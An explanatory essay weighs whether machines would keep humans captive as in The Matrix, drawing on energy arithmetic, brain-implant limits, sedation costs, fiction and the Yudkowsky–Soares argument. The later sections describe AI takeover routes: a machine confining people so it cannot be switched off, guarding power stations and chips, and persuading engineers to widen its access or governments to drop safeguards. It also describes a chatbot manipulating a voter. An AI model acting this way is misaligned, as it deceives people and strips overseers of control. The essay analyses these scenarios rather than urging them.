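# Would machines keep humans passive, as in The Matrix? Why the scenario is judged implausible and why the question stays open

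## What the Matrix-style scenario claims

The Matrix-style scenario is the idea that machines might keep a living human population physically captive and passive, either by feeding people a false world or by sedating them. It is named after the science fiction film *The Matrix* (1999), by Wachowski and Wachowski. The hero, Neo, is a computer programmer who believes he is living in 1999. A rebel named Morpheus wakes him and tells him that the year is closer to 2199. Early in the twenty-first century, people built an artificial intelligence that produced a race of machines, and humans and machines went to war, though Morpheus does not know who struck first. Humans darkened the sky to cut off the machines' solar power, so the machines now grow humans in fields, seal them in pods and use their bodies for energy. The Matrix is the computer-generated version of 1999 that the captives experience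 instead of the pods.

In The Matrix, the machines keep people for energy and use a false world to keep them passive. Morpheus sums up the false world's purpose in one word, "Control", and in a transcript from the Library of Social Science he ends the speech by holding up a battery.

### Four claims in one

Someone who finds this story absurd may be rejecting only one piece of it. The scenario bundles four claims:

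- Machines keep humans alive, although they have the power not to.
- They hold people's bodies, so that nobody can walk away.
- They falsify or dull people's experience, so that few people try.
- They have a reason for going to all this trouble.

Each of these claims can be true while the others are false. Machines that had taken over the world might leave humans alive and free, much as people leave most wild birds alone. They might lock people up without hiding it from them. They might deceive people who still go about their ordinary lives. Captivity could even have no sensible reason behind it and be a side effect of a badly worded instruction.

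The claims should be judged separately, because a good objection to one is not necessarily an objection to all. In *Why Make a Matrix?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom dismisses the use of human brains as batteries as a "daft idea" but lists motives he finds more believable. Future historians might replay their own past or explore how it could have gone differently. Perhaps Napoleon conquered Europe in their history, and they built our world to find out what would have followed from his defeat. Artists might make worlds as others make operas, and a tourist trade might offer holidays in past ages. Even if the battery story fails, these motives could explain why somebody would build a false world. But none of them requires pods, so they don't support the claim that machines will hold human bodies.

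The full scenario also requires all four claims to be true, so it can be no more probable than the least probable of them. For illustration, if each claim had an even chance of being true given the ones before it, the full scenario would have a one in sixteen chance. The claims are related, since machines with a use for people are more likely to keep them alive.

### The terms, and four cases

In *simulated captivity*, the captives experience a simulated world that they believe is real. In *sedation*, drugs or brain stimulation keep the captives passive, with or without a simulated world. Both forms of the scenario require something to have physical control of the captives' bodies already.

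*Persuasion* means changing what people believe or do by communicating with them, honestly or not, and requires no such hold over them. *Manipulation* is influence that bypasses people's judgment by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses. A doctor who uses accurate figures to talk a patient out of smoking has persuaded the patient without manipulating them.

*Embodiment* means having a body, such as a robot, with which to act directly on the physical world. *Autonomy*, for an AI system, means choosing and pursuing steps towards a goal over time without a person directing each step. The machines in the film have both, but a machine can have one without the other. A welding arm in a car factory has a body, but it repeats a path that an engineer programmed. A software agent that spends an hour planning and booking a trip has some autonomy and no body.

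Neo, who is kept in a pod, fits the definition of simulated captivity exactly. When he wakes and learns the truth, he is still submerged, with cables running into him. He gets out only because the structure ejects him and Morpheus's ship picks him up. His muscles have wasted away, and his eyes hurt because he has never used them. The deception kept him from struggling, but the pod physically confined him. To hold a population this way, machines would therefore need bodies of some kind, or at least control of a lot of physical equipment.

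Sedation can keep a person content without deceiving them, since they may know where they are but no longer mind. It is part of the Matrix-style scenario only if a machine controls both the dose and whether the person can leave. Someone who takes the same drug at home and can stop is not a captive, and neither is a surgical patient who agreed to temporary anesthesia. Addiction blurs the line because an addict may be formally free to stop but unable to do so in practice.

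A person deceived by a chatbot is still free to go anywhere. Suppose the chatbot tells a voter that the polling station has closed when it is still open, and the voter stays at home. That is manipulation, and for that evening it has the same effect as locking the voter in. The chatbot needed no body to do this and hardly any autonomy, since one false reply was enough and a human operator may have written the instruction behind it. If the polling station had really closed, the same statement would have been honest persuasion. A mistake is harder to classify. The voter still loses the vote, but nothing was aimed at that result, so "error" seems the better word, unless the system's training has rewarded it for winning people over whether or not its answers are true.

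Another case is a person who lets an assistant make every decision, from which groceries to buy to whom to marry. This person's body is free, so the claim about captive bodies, one of the four, is plainly false here, though from a distance their life might look about as passive as life in a pod. Everything the assistant tells them may be accurate, and they may not even be open to persuasion in the usual sense, because they have stopped asking for reasons. The assistant needs far more autonomy than the chatbot did, but still no body. Whether the person counts as passive seems to depend on whether they could take the decisions back and would still know how to make them, which none of the definitions covers.

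### The brain in a vat and the simulation argument

Two philosophical arguments about false worlds are now associated with the film and are easy to confuse with the scenario. One goes back to René Descartes (1596–1650), who imagined an evil demon that causes us to have false beliefs about external objects. In the modern version, as Bostrom retells it, a mad scientist keeps someone's removed brain in a vat and feeds it electrical signals that copy the input it would have received from a quite different world. Everything would appear the same either way, so how can anyone know that they are not such a brain?

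The film borrows a philosophical problem about knowledge but lets its hero, Neo, escape, which the philosophical version does not allow. Bostrom thinks Neo should be less sure that he has escaped. Neo has learned that convincing false worlds exist and has lived in one, so he has good reason to suspect that his escape is also an illusion.

The brain in a vat offers no positive ground for believing that anyone is in a vat. At best, Bostrom argues, it shows that we cannot completely exclude the possibility, and we remain free to treat it as negligible. He intends his own simulation argument to do more. It takes for granted that science is broadly right about the world, including about what computers could one day do, and it concludes that at least one of three things is true:

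- Almost every civilization at our stage goes extinct before it reaches technological maturity.
- Almost no mature civilization has any interest in building simulated worlds with people like us in them.
- Almost all people with our kind of experiences live in simulations.

The argument compares the number of simulated people with the number of real ones. Bostrom estimates that a single planet-sized computer could simulate the entire mental history of humankind using less than a millionth of its power for one second. Suppose, for illustration, that only one civilization in a thousand matures and runs such simulations, but that each of those civilizations simulates a million histories, all as populous as a real one. There are then a thousand simulated histories for each real one, and about 999 people in every 1,000 are simulated. This result holds unless either the share of civilizations that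 survive to maturity or the amount of simulating they do is close to zero. Bostrom sees no strong evidence for or against any of the three possibilities, and he considers it quite reasonable to put the probability that we live in a simulation at something like 20%.

The argument assumes that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a brain would be conscious. Bostrom reports that many philosophers and cognitive scientists accept this, though their agreement does not prove it. If simulated brains are enough, keeping biological humans in tanks would be a wasteful way to populate a false world. The simulated people in Bostrom's argument have no bodies outside the simulation for a machine to hold.

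So neither argument is a forecast of what AI will do to people. Someone could accept the 20% and still think that no AI will ever imprison anybody, or expect mass captivity within the century without doubting that the world is real. Such a forecast also needs different evidence. No observation could count against Descartes' demon, because the demon would have produced it, whereas a forecast about AI depends on what use machines would have for people, what resources it would take to hold them, and how readily people follow what a machine tells them.

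### Forerunners in fiction

Long before *The Matrix* (1999), writers imagined humanity passive in the care of machines, mostly without a false world. In Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), the human race lives underground, each person alone in a hexagonal room. Vashti, who lectures on music, sits in a mechanical armchair and presses buttons for food, clothing, a bath or literature. She knows several thousand people and sees them on a glowing plate. She finds direct experience repellent. On an air-ship over the Himalayas, she asks the attendant to cover the window because the mountains give her no ideas.

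People built the Machine to serve them, and no enemy put Vashti there. By her time nobody understands the whole Machine, and her son Kuno complains that "we cannot make it do our will now". Vashti knows exactly where she is, and she can open her door with a button. But the arrangement does involve force. The authorities destroy infants who seem likely to grow up strong. When Kuno climbs out through an old ventilation shaft, the Machine's repair apparatus drags him back, and the Central Committee threatens him with exposure to the outer air, which the inhabitants regard as a death sentence. These measures affect only the few who want to leave. When the authorities later abolish the respirators people need to visit the surface, almost everyone accepts it quietly, and the lecturers decide that second-hand ideas are better than first-hand ones.

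Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, 1947) comes closer to a takeover. Small black robots called humanoids, all controlled by a single brain on a distant planet, arrive in the town of Two Rivers. Their Prime Directive is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." They offer every household a free trial, ask people to sign over their property in exchange for service, and deposit enough money at the local bank to reassure it. Underhill, who sells an older kind of robot, loses a salesman whose new humanoid has told him he no longer needs to work. Underhill then loses his credit, and then his business. A humanoid on police duty tells him that driving is too dangerous for humans and that every car will soon have a humanoid at the wheel. Another, asking for his signature, tells him that he really has no choice.

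Up to this point the humanoids have used almost only salesmanship and superior competence. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, an essay comparing the humanoids with Isaac Asimov's robots, describes how they operate on the brains of people who keep objecting, removing the impulse to rebel and even the memory of rebellion. The inventor of the humanoids tries to destroy their central brain, fails, and comes back from surgery happy and with no memory of his former life. The surgery is similar to sedation, except that it doesn't need to be repeated. Underhill ends the story sitting with folded hands, because there is nothing left for him to do.

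By the late 1990s, the false world had become the fashionable part of the idea. SF Encyclopedia's *Matrix, The* lists four other films of 1998 and 1999 in which people awaken from simulated worlds and lives, among them *The Truman Show* and *Dark City*, and credits *The Matrix* with bringing major themes of written science fiction to a much wider public. The film differs from the two older stories as much in its machines' motive as in its false world. Forster's Machine and Williamson's humanoids look after people because people built them to. The machines in the film won a war and owe their captives nothing, so Wachowski and Wachowski had to give them a use for human bodies.

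## The view that machines would have no use for captive humans

The machines in the film keep people because they need energy. The simplest objection to the Matrix-style scenario is that neither energy nor anything else would give real machines a reason to do so. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this objection in two online supplements to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect a superintelligence, meaning an AI system much more capable than humans at almost every mental task, to kill everyone if companies race to build one. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* they write that people would survive only if they stayed useful to the AI or if it cared about them in particular. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* they explain why they don't expect the usefulness to last. Together the two pages give an argument with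 three premises:

1. A machine with the power to choose will keep humans only if they serve its goals or it cares about them.
2. Almost any service that humans could perform has a cheaper source.
3. A machine is unlikely to care about humans by default.

If all three are true, the machine will probably not keep humans, in pods or anywhere else.

The first premise is easier to defend for captivity than for survival. A machine might leave people alive out of indifference, but keeping them captive takes effort, which it would make only in pursuit of some goal, even a badly worded one.

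Most of the weight falls on the second premise, and for the film's own motive it comes down to arithmetic.

### Humans as a power source

In the transcript from the Library of Social Science, Morpheus tells Neo that the human body produces "over 25,000 BTUs of body heat" and more bioelectricity than a 120-volt battery. Neither figure measures power, because volts measure electrical pressure and a BTU (British thermal unit) is an amount of energy. The power depends on how long the body takes to produce the heat. Producing 25,000 BTUs a day would mean about 305 watts per captive and require each to eat some 6,300 kilocalories daily, while producing that much in an hour would mean more than 7,000 watts, over four times the output of a sprinter. Wheeler (2017), in *Why are Humans used as Batteries (a power source) in the Matrix?*, cites a more realistic estimate of 6,000 to 10,000 BTUs a day,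 which is 73 to 122 watts.

Estimating from food intake gives a similar figure. A body at rest turns nearly all the energy in its food into heat, so a diet of 2,000 kilocalories (8.4 million joules) a day yields about 97 watts, roughly the power of an incandescent light bulb.

Heat is not electricity, however, and physics limits how much of it any engine can turn into useful work. The limit, which engineers call the Carnot efficiency, depends on how much hotter the source is than its surroundings:

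maximum efficiency = (body temperature − surrounding temperature) ÷ body temperature

The temperatures are in kelvin, measured from absolute zero. For a body at 37°C (310 K) in a room at 20°C (293 K), the result is 17 ÷ 310, or about 5.5%. Starner (1996) did this calculation in *Human-powered wearable computing*, three years before the film came out, to see whether body heat could replace the batteries in a wearable computer. At this limit, 97 watts of heat would yield about 5 watts.

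The machines could also burn the food instead of feeding it to humans. A power plant that turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity would get about 39 watts from the same meals.

| What happens to 2,000 kcal of food a day | Watts per person | Gigawatts for 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| A body turns it into heat | 97 | 775 |
| A perfect engine turns that body heat into work, at 20°C | 5.3 | 42 |
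| A 40% efficient plant burns the food instead | 39 | 310 |

Each captive therefore leaves the machines with about 33 watts less than they would have without the captive. The total power from captives would also be small. *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, published in the trade publication Enlit World in April 2026, reported that the world's data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. Even if machines had seized all of humanity that year and run perfect engines on its body heat, they would not have had enough power to keep those data centers running.

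Real engines would recover less energy. Starner notes that about a quarter of a resting body's heat leaves as evaporated water from the skin and lungs, which would cut the 5 watts to 4. (Captives submerged in liquid, as Neo is, would lose less this way.) Also, when skin touches a cold surface, its blood vessels narrow and the skin cools, which reduces the temperature difference the engine depends on. Starner concludes that the wearer would need something like a wet suit, and that a more convenient neck brace would recover at most about a third of a watt.

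Body heat could yield more work if the surroundings were far colder than 20°C, as they may be in the film, where humans have darkened the sky. But the surroundings would have to fall to about −87°C before even a perfect engine running on body heat matched the plant's 40% efficiency, and the plant would gain from the cold as well. Making the captives exercise would also be less efficient than the plant. By Starner's figures, a person walking briskly burns 324 watts, and the fall of their heels carries 67 watts, about a fifth of that. Captives who exercised would no longer be passive, either.

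Without sunlight, the machines also could not grow food for their captives. According to Morpheus, they liquefy the dead and feed them to the living, but the dead would not provide enough food. Starner estimates that the fat of an average 68-kilogram person contains about 390 million joules, enough to feed one captive for about 46 days. Someone who lived to seventy on this diet would need the fat of about 550 other people. Including protein would lower that number somewhat, but not enough to sustain the population.

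Morpheus mentions one other energy source, "a form of fusion". Wheeler repeats the question of why machines with fusion would use people at all. He adds that if they did need a biological generator, cows would be better, since they eat plants and do not rebel.

### Humans as processors

Many fans prefer a different explanation, in which the machines use human brains to compute. Neil Gaiman's short story "Goliath" uses this premise. Its narrator describes the captives as "cheap memory chips for some computer the size of the world", as quoted in *Matrix Comics*, a fan summary on Matrix Resolutions. When a missile kills 200,000 people who are wired together in parallel, the machines bring up a backup, as a technician would after a server failure.

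Fans often add that early scripts of *The Matrix* had this idea and that studio executives found it too complicated for audiences. This is unconfirmed. Game Rant states that the Wachowskis have said they planned a human neural network, but it gives no source and calls the part about the studio a rumor. According to Screen Rant, the directors said in a DVD commentary that they "originally had a different idea", without saying what it was. Even that is doubtful, because LearnOutLoud reports that the directors refused to record a commentary for the boxed set. The essay *Animals in The Matrix* describes an unsuccessful search for evidence of the earlier drafts.

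"Goliath" is the best clue because Gaiman wrote it for the film's official website after reading the script, according to JWE's *Neil Gaiman's "Goliath"*. But he may have invented the processors himself, perhaps because the idea of humans as batteries bothered him too. The 2021 sequel, *The Matrix Resurrections*, went back to using humans for power.

Using captive humans for computing makes much more sense than using them as batteries. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts. A specialized AI rack can use more than 100 kilowatts, according to IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026), which is as much as 5,000 brains. This comparison slightly overstates the brain's advantage, because the machines would also have to feed the rest of the body. Each captive's food could have produced 39 watts of electricity, so running the rack is equivalent to feeding about 2,600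 people.

Sending work to those people and getting results back is harder. Someone who types 60 words a minute produces about five characters, or 40 bits, a second. An ordinary home internet connection of 100 million bits a second carries 2.5 million times as much, so all 2,600 captives typing at once would use about a thousandth of its capacity. Electrodes in the brain, like the cables in the film, might be much faster than typing, but every brain is wired differently and none evolved to run outside programs. The simulation of life in 1999 would also keep each captive's brain busy all day. Gaiman's narrator gets around this by supposing that dreaming takes only a tiny fraction of the brain.

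Engineers have started to compute with living neurons, which provides some evidence of how useful they are. The Australian company Cortical Labs sells a unit called the CL1, in which human neurons grow across a chip. The chip stimulates the cells with electrical signals representing a task or a simulated setting, reads their response and feeds back the result, so the cells can adapt. TechSpot's *That Doom-running, human brain cell-powered computer is headed for data centers* reports that a CL1 has run the video game Doom and that the company plans a site in Melbourne with 120 units and one in Singapore with up to 1,000. Stan (2026) reported in *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* that the first 20 went live in Singapore in August 2026.

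So far there is little evidence that neurons make good hardware. IO+ reports 800,000 neurons per unit and 16 million for the rack, about as many as a frog has, while TechSpot reports only 200,000 per unit. The cells last about six months, and nobody has published a benchmark comparing the rack with ordinary servers. The units are also much less energy-efficient than a brain. Cortical Labs says a CL1 draws about 25 watts, slightly more than a whole brain of 86 billion neurons. Even using IO+'s higher count, that is over 100,000 times as much power per neuron. Much of the power presumably goes to the electronics and to keeping the cells alive, so later versions may be far more efficient.

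Even if neurons turn out to be excellent processors, that would be no reason to keep people, because machines could grow neural tissue without them. The CL1's neurons come from stem cells in a laboratory, and nobody had to raise a child, feed a body or build a false world to get them.

The machine might instead want something done that only a complete human mind can do. Simulated brains would still be a better choice than captive humans, because they need no food and the machine could copy or pause them. Bostrom also considers them a more efficient way to populate a false world than bodies in pods.

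This answer assumes that machines can simulate a brain in enough detail, which nobody can do yet. A machine that took over before learning how might find some human abilities irreplaceable for a while. But it would then need people at work, repairing power lines or running laboratories, so it would lose the most by putting everyone in pods during this period.

### Humans as a source of data

Finally, a curious machine might keep people because they are interesting. *AI Needs Us?*, a post by Dekan on the forum LessWrong, argues that a superintelligence that wants to maximize its knowledge must avoid destroying humanity. Dekan says a model is always simpler than the thing it models, as a map is simpler than a city. He uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data, to argue that no model of humans is adequate. If the shortest program for a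 human life is as long as the life itself, the machine can learn how that life goes only by observing it.

Dekan adds an argument from chaos. To predict the ninth collision on a billiard table, you have to account for the gravity of a person standing beside it, and to predict the fifty-sixth, you have to account for every elementary particle in the universe. A society is surely harder to predict. And if the machine built a simulation detailed enough to be accurate, the people in it might be conscious, in which case switching it off would kill them.

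However, being hard to compress is common. There are 2ⁿ different strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten bits shorter, so a program can save more than ten bits on fewer than one string in a thousand. Nearly all possible data is therefore incompressible, and most of it is noise. A record of coin tosses is hard to compress, and so is the exact position of every molecule in a jar of air. If chaotic behavior were a reason for a machine to preserve humans, it would also be a reason to preserve a billiard table, since the motion of the balls is chaotic too.

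A commenter on the post makes a similar objection with the digits of pi. The only way to learn more of them is to keep computing, so by Dekan's reasoning a curious machine should turn everything, including humans, into computers to calculate them. Dekan replies that a superintelligence would prefer to study more complex things, and that humanity is more complex than pi. Humanity is more complex in Kolmogorov's sense, because a short program generates pi, but in that sense the jar of air is also more complex than pi. Dekan needs a measure of complexity that ranks people well above noise, and he doesn't give one.

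The stated plan of xAI, the company founded by Elon Musk, was to make its AI care about truth and curiosity so that it would value the humans who generate truths. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this would help. They suggest taking any concrete measure of "truth" that a superintelligence might pursue and asking whether the present human population is the best way to score on it. Even if the machine liked the sort of truths that people tend to utter, they argue, keeping people around to talk would not be the best way to get more such truths. Another of Dekan's commenters argues that humanity simply happens to exist, as rocks do, and that a machine could create far more interesting things on purpose.

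One version of the data argument holds up better against this. A commenter suggests that a machine might want to predict the civilizations behind other AIs it could meet in space, and might need real humans to check its simulations against. It might then run physical experiments with real people on thousands of real planets, each under a fake sky. Of the proposed motives, this one comes closest to the film, since the inhabitants would be both deceived and unable to leave. But it depends on a series of guesses, namely that the machine would care about other AIs in space, find its simulations inadequate, and still find them inadequate after collecting its data. Another comment in the same discussion points out that the machine would no longer need the people once the simulations worked. It is also unclear whether checking a simulation would take eight billion people.

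### The general claim and the case of horses

Machines might have uses for humans other than as batteries, processors or sources of data, and refuting these three can't rule out a fourth. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore try to show that the next proposed use will fail in the same way. As an example, they consider whether a machine that values symmetry would protect humans, who are symmetrical and manufacture car wheels, which are more symmetrical still.

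They give three replies, conceding more each time. The machine could rearrange the atoms of people and factories into something more symmetrical. If its taste were so odd that only humans satisfied it, the people now alive would not be the most symmetrical humans possible, so it would clone or breed better ones. And if it did keep humans, letting them roam free would not be the most efficient way to store them, so they would "probably" end up in farms, like hens kept for eggs.

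Yudkowsky and Soares mention the pods in *The Matrix* as an example of the mistake they are describing, because there are better ways to make heat and electricity. They argue that captivity is improbable because machines are unlikely to find humans useful. Yet on their own account, a machine would confine humans if it found a use for their bodies that nothing else could serve. People who cite the argument against the film usually give this point too little attention.

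The claim that machines would have no use for captive humans is persuasive when the machine has a single goal and can build nearly anything. It is weaker when one arrangement serves several purposes at once. Wheeler gives an example within the film's story, supposing that the machines have a law under which anything without a purpose must go, and that some of them oppose killing humans. Using people for power is then a legal fiction. It is a very poor way to generate power, but it gives every human a purpose, contains them safely, adds a little energy and prevents a civil war among the machines.

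Wheeler's machine law explains a film and should not be treated as a forecast, but the structure of the compromise is realistic. Institutions often settle on arrangements that no single purpose would justify, and a world with many AI systems might do so too. However, Wheeler's compromise works only because some of the machines don't want humans dead. He still finds no use for people, and explains the pods by dropping the third premise, that machines will not care.

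Yudkowsky and Soares use horses to show what happens when a species stops being useful. In the early twentieth century, cars and other machines took over most of horses' work, and the horse population fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910. Some horses remained useful on farms, in sport and as a luxury for the rich, and others survived because their owners loved them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the fall would have been steeper if people had been able to buy artificial horses that were cheaper, more affectionate and more fun to ride.

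The analogy with horses is especially good at showing that a population can collapse without hostility. The number of horses fell because millions of people separately decided to buy a car or a tractor. A fall of 80% would reduce the human population from eight billion to 1.6 billion.

The comparison with horses is a weaker guide to how complete the replacement would be. Horses provided one main service, pulling and carrying, and a single family of inventions replaced it. Humans do many things, and machines might take these over unevenly, over decades. People also have a say in their replacement that horses lacked, because they own the factories and write the laws, at least at first. These differences could slow the process or let people stop it. But the argument is about a superintelligence that has already taken over, and the differences give it no new reason to keep people.

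### What follows if the argument is right

These points make the film's energy motive hopeless and the alternatives weak. Someone who expects machines to keep humans in pods for their energy, neurons or data should be able to name a service that a machine with advanced technology could not get more easily elsewhere, and so far nobody has named a convincing one.

A machine with no use for humans may still endanger them, because it may have a use for what they are made of and what they depend on. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the AI could get more out of our matter and energy by rearranging them. They reject the pods because they expect something worse, and the claim that humans would be useless to machines is part of their argument for extinction.

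The argument also has little bearing on a machine whose goal refers to people. The second premise compares ways of getting something, such as electricity. If the goal is that living humans should exist in some condition, there may be no substitute for them, however many resources it takes to keep them alive. An argument about efficiency cannot settle whether AI developers might produce such a goal, by design or by accident, or whether a machine might care about people just a little.

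A machine that had no use for humans could still fear being switched off, or at least act to prevent it, and so have a reason to confine them. Societies imprison people for reasons other than their productivity, and Morpheus says that the Matrix is for control. But a machine that wanted only to stop people from interfering would have to compare the resources needed to keep them in pods with those needed for its other options.

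## The view that captivity is a costly way to control people

A machine might want people's labor, their resources, or only to be left alone. It could probably achieve any of these aims with less effort by leaving people free to move about than by keeping them in pods.

Labor is the easiest aim to judge, because a sedated person does no work. Captives in a simulation could do some if the machines gave them real tasks disguised as jobs in the simulated world. For example, the machines could have used the code that Neo writes in the simulated 1999. But he would have written the same code at a real desk for a salary, and paid for his own food and housing. Captives also couldn't do physical work, such as laying cable or repairing turbines, from inside a pod.

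If a machine wants land, metals or electricity, locking up the owners would stop them from objecting, but they would still need some of those resources to live. Growing food is the largest human use of land, and captives would still have to be fed. A machine could instead buy the resources if it had money, or take them by force if it had an army, without keeping people in pods.

Captivity seems most useful if the machine wants to stop people from interfering with it, since someone unconscious in a tank can't shut it down. But the machine only has to prevent the few things that threaten it, such as people building a rival AI or cutting the power to its data centers. Guarding power stations and controlling the supply of advanced chips might be enough. Similarly, governments that fear a coup watch the army and leave most of the country alone. Whether such limited control would work depends largely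 on how many people could do serious harm. If anyone with a laptop could destroy the machine, watching a few thousand generals and engineers would not protect it, and holding everyone captive would seem less excessive.

### What a convincing false world would need

Simulated captivity means replacing what the senses send to the brain, reading what the captive is trying to do, and keeping the real body still. Sight is probably the hardest sense to replace. In *Toward Long-Term Communication With the Brain in the Blind by Intracortical Stimulation*, Fernández, Alfaro and González-López (2020) report that each optic nerve has about 1 to 1.5 million fibers and conclude that encoding a scene as the retina does would take at least a million parallel channels.

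The best visual implants have far fewer. PRIMA, a chip that surgeons place under the retina of people with a form of macular degeneration, has 378 pixels. New Atlas' *Wireless retinal implant approved for sale across 30 countries* reports that 26 of the 32 patients who completed a year's assessment could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart. *The Role of Scalp EEG Recordings During Cortical Visual Prosthesis Testing* (Stephan, Troyk and colleagues, 2025) describes two blind men with 400 and 512 electrodes in the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight. BISC, a paper-thin chip that rests on the surface of the brain, has the most, with 16,384 channels for stimulation according to Columbia Engineering's *Silicon Chips on the Brain* (2025). However, it had been used in people only for short recordings during surgery.

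| Device | Channels for stimulation | Share of a million-fiber optic nerve | Use in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRIMA retinal implant | 378 | 0.04% | Approved for sale in Europe |
| Larger visual cortex implant | 512 | 0.05% | One participant |
| BISC chip | 16,384 | 1.6% | Short recordings during surgery |

At one channel per fiber, a machine would need at least 61 BISC chips for each eye. The 1,024 electrodes in Neuralink's better-known N1 implant pick up signals from the brain, as Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts* explains, but they don't supply a picture. No patient had yet received Blindsight, the company's implant for blind people, in November 2026, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*.

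Adding electrodes does not necessarily improve the picture. Stimulating the visual cortex produces spots of light called phosphenes, and with large electrodes on the brain's surface, several can merge into a shapeless blur. *Advances in neuroprostheses* reports that in monkeys, 1,024 channels conveyed the direction of a movement with 70–80% accuracy. Each brain also needs its own calibration. Stephan's team measured how much current it took to produce a phosphene for 2,030 combinations of electrode and settings, repeating some measurements up to 55 times over as many as 1,022 days. Software could make this much faster, but it would still have to map each captive's brain separately.

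The false world would also have to last a lifetime. According to Fernández and colleagues, most electrodes inside the cortex last several months or a few years at most. Paradromics (2026), which makes brain implants, has since announced more than four years of stable recordings in two sheep. That is encouraging, but recording only involves reading signals from the brain, and sending signals in can also cause seizures. Stephan and colleagues report that of the 40 people known to have had implants in the visual cortex, eight had seizures caused by the stimulation, and one of them died. Tu (2026) reviews the clinical evidence in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, finds small groups of patients and incomplete long-term follow-up, and declines to treat any type of implant as generally safe.

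Hearing is further along, since cochlear implants already let many deaf people hear and learn language. Touch is spread over the whole body. *Data-driven design guide for vibrotactile display layouts by continuous mapping* cites estimates of up to 241 touch fibers per square centimeter in the fingertips, but about 9 on the trunk and 13 on the arms. At 10 per square centimeter, the 1.7 square meters of an adult's skin would contain 170,000 touch fibers. The hands would add more, and pain and temperature use other fibers.

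To simulate movement, the machine must also read signals from the brain. It must detect that a captive means to walk, show them the street moving past, and keep their real legs still. The brain does something similar to the last step when it blocks most muscles during dreams. Paralyzed volunteers with Neuralink implants can move a cursor and play chess by thought, but this is much simpler than controlling a body as it walks through a crowd.

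All this assumes a simulated world as detailed as ours, but a less detailed one might be enough. Fernández and colleagues cite simulation studies suggesting that 625 electrodes could be enough to read slowly and navigate a complicated environment. Someone who had grown up with such blurry vision would have nothing to compare it with. The machine could also skip the visual implant and put a screen in front of a healthy eye, which would use all million fibers of the optic nerve at once. But a captive with a working body could take the headset off. The engineering is so demanding because the film's captives have to feel that they are moving freely while they lie still.

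### What lasting sedation does to a body

Sedating people doesn't require a simulated world, and hospitals sedate patients every day. Most of the evidence on its effects comes from intensive care, where patients are already very ill, so it probably overstates the harm to healthy captives.

People kept passive would lose muscle first. *The rate and assessment of muscle wasting during critical illness*, a meta-analysis of 52 studies, found that critically ill patients can lose more than 15% of their muscle mass in one week. *Early skeletal muscle loss and clinical outcomes in critically ill patients* reported that 53.9% of its patients lost at least a tenth of the cross-section of a thigh muscle within a week of admission. This loss might suit a captor that wants passive bodies, but it rules out waking people up to work.

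Infection is more dangerous. Deeply sedated patients often depend on a ventilator, and *How much is too much?* links excessive sedation to longer ventilation, more pneumonia and more deaths. According to *Comparative effectiveness and clinical credibility of nurse-implementable sedation strategies*, more than 30% of patients who spend over 48 hours on a ventilator die in the hospital, although their illnesses must account for many of those deaths.

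*Palliative care in the intensive care unit* reports that up to 80% of ventilated patients develop delirium, an acute state of confusion. Studies disagree on whether deeper sedation makes it more likely. *The impact of sedation depth on the occurrence of delirium and prognosis* pools 11 studies and finds 34% higher odds of delirium and 71% higher odds of death under deep sedation. *Sedation as an Immunomodulator of Inflammatory Responses in the Lung–Brain Axis* cites a larger meta-analysis in which the randomized trials showed no link between deeper sedation and delirium. The trials deserve more weight here because doctors tend to sedate the sickest patients most deeply. Either way, delirium would be a problem for a captor, since delirious people can be agitated and hard to control.

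After severe brain injuries, however, some people live for months or even decades with little or no awareness, according to *Needs and Quality of Life of Caregivers of Patients*. They survive because other people look after them. *Best Evidence Summary for the Improvement and Management of Disorders of Consciousness* lists the care they need: turning the body to prevent pressure sores, keeping the airway open and moist, helping to bring up phlegm, feeding, cleaning the mouth and checking for clots in the veins. A machine that sedated a population would have to provide this care to every person each day.

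A milder drug that left people awake and content would avoid most of that work, since they could feed and wash themselves. But they could also leave, so the machine would need walls and guards again, and its costs would be closer to those of a prison.

### Prices per person per year

Present prices give a rough idea of how much work each method takes. In the United States, a day of intensive care with a ventilator cost $3,968 in 2002 prices once a patient had passed the expensive first days, according to *Daily cost of an intensive care unit day*. Today's figure is presumably higher. A federal prison place cost $47,162 in fiscal year 2024, according to the latest Bureau of Prisons figure, reported in PolicyRisk's *Government Releases Official Price Tag for Federal Prison Stay* (2025). An illustrative price for the chatbot is $20 a month, which OpenAI charged for the paid version of ChatGPT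 when it launched in 2023.

| Method | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care with a ventilator (US, 2002 prices) | $3,968 | $1.45 million |
| Federal prison (US, fiscal 2024) | $129 | $47,162 |
| Daily chatbot conversation (illustrative) | $0.66 | $240 |

Prison costs about 200 times as much as conversation with a chatbot, and intensive care about 6,000 times as much. The chatbot would still be cheaper than prison even if it cost $100 a day. Users often pay for the chatbot themselves, so whoever wants to influence them may pay nothing.

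Imprisoning eight billion people would cost $377 trillion a year at the U.S. federal rate per inmate. That is roughly three times what the world economy produces, and all the workers who produce it would be imprisoned too.

A prison holds nearly everyone in it, however, while a conversation changes only some people's minds. Conversation costs less than prison per person controlled if it works on more than about one person in 200. That low success rate is enough if the machine wants labor, because it can hire the people who agree and ignore the rest. If the machine wants people not to interfere, cost per person is a poor measure, because even one person it fails to convince may cut its power.

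### The order of events

The pods would also come too late to help a machine win power. To put billions of people in them, it would first have to defeat or take over the police and the armies, and build the pods while people still had the means to stop it. A machine that could do all this would already have most of the control that captivity is supposed to provide. A weaker machine could still use persuasion. It might convince an engineer to give it wider access, or a government that its safeguards were unnecessary. Persuasion can therefore contribute to an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive power over humanity against its will.

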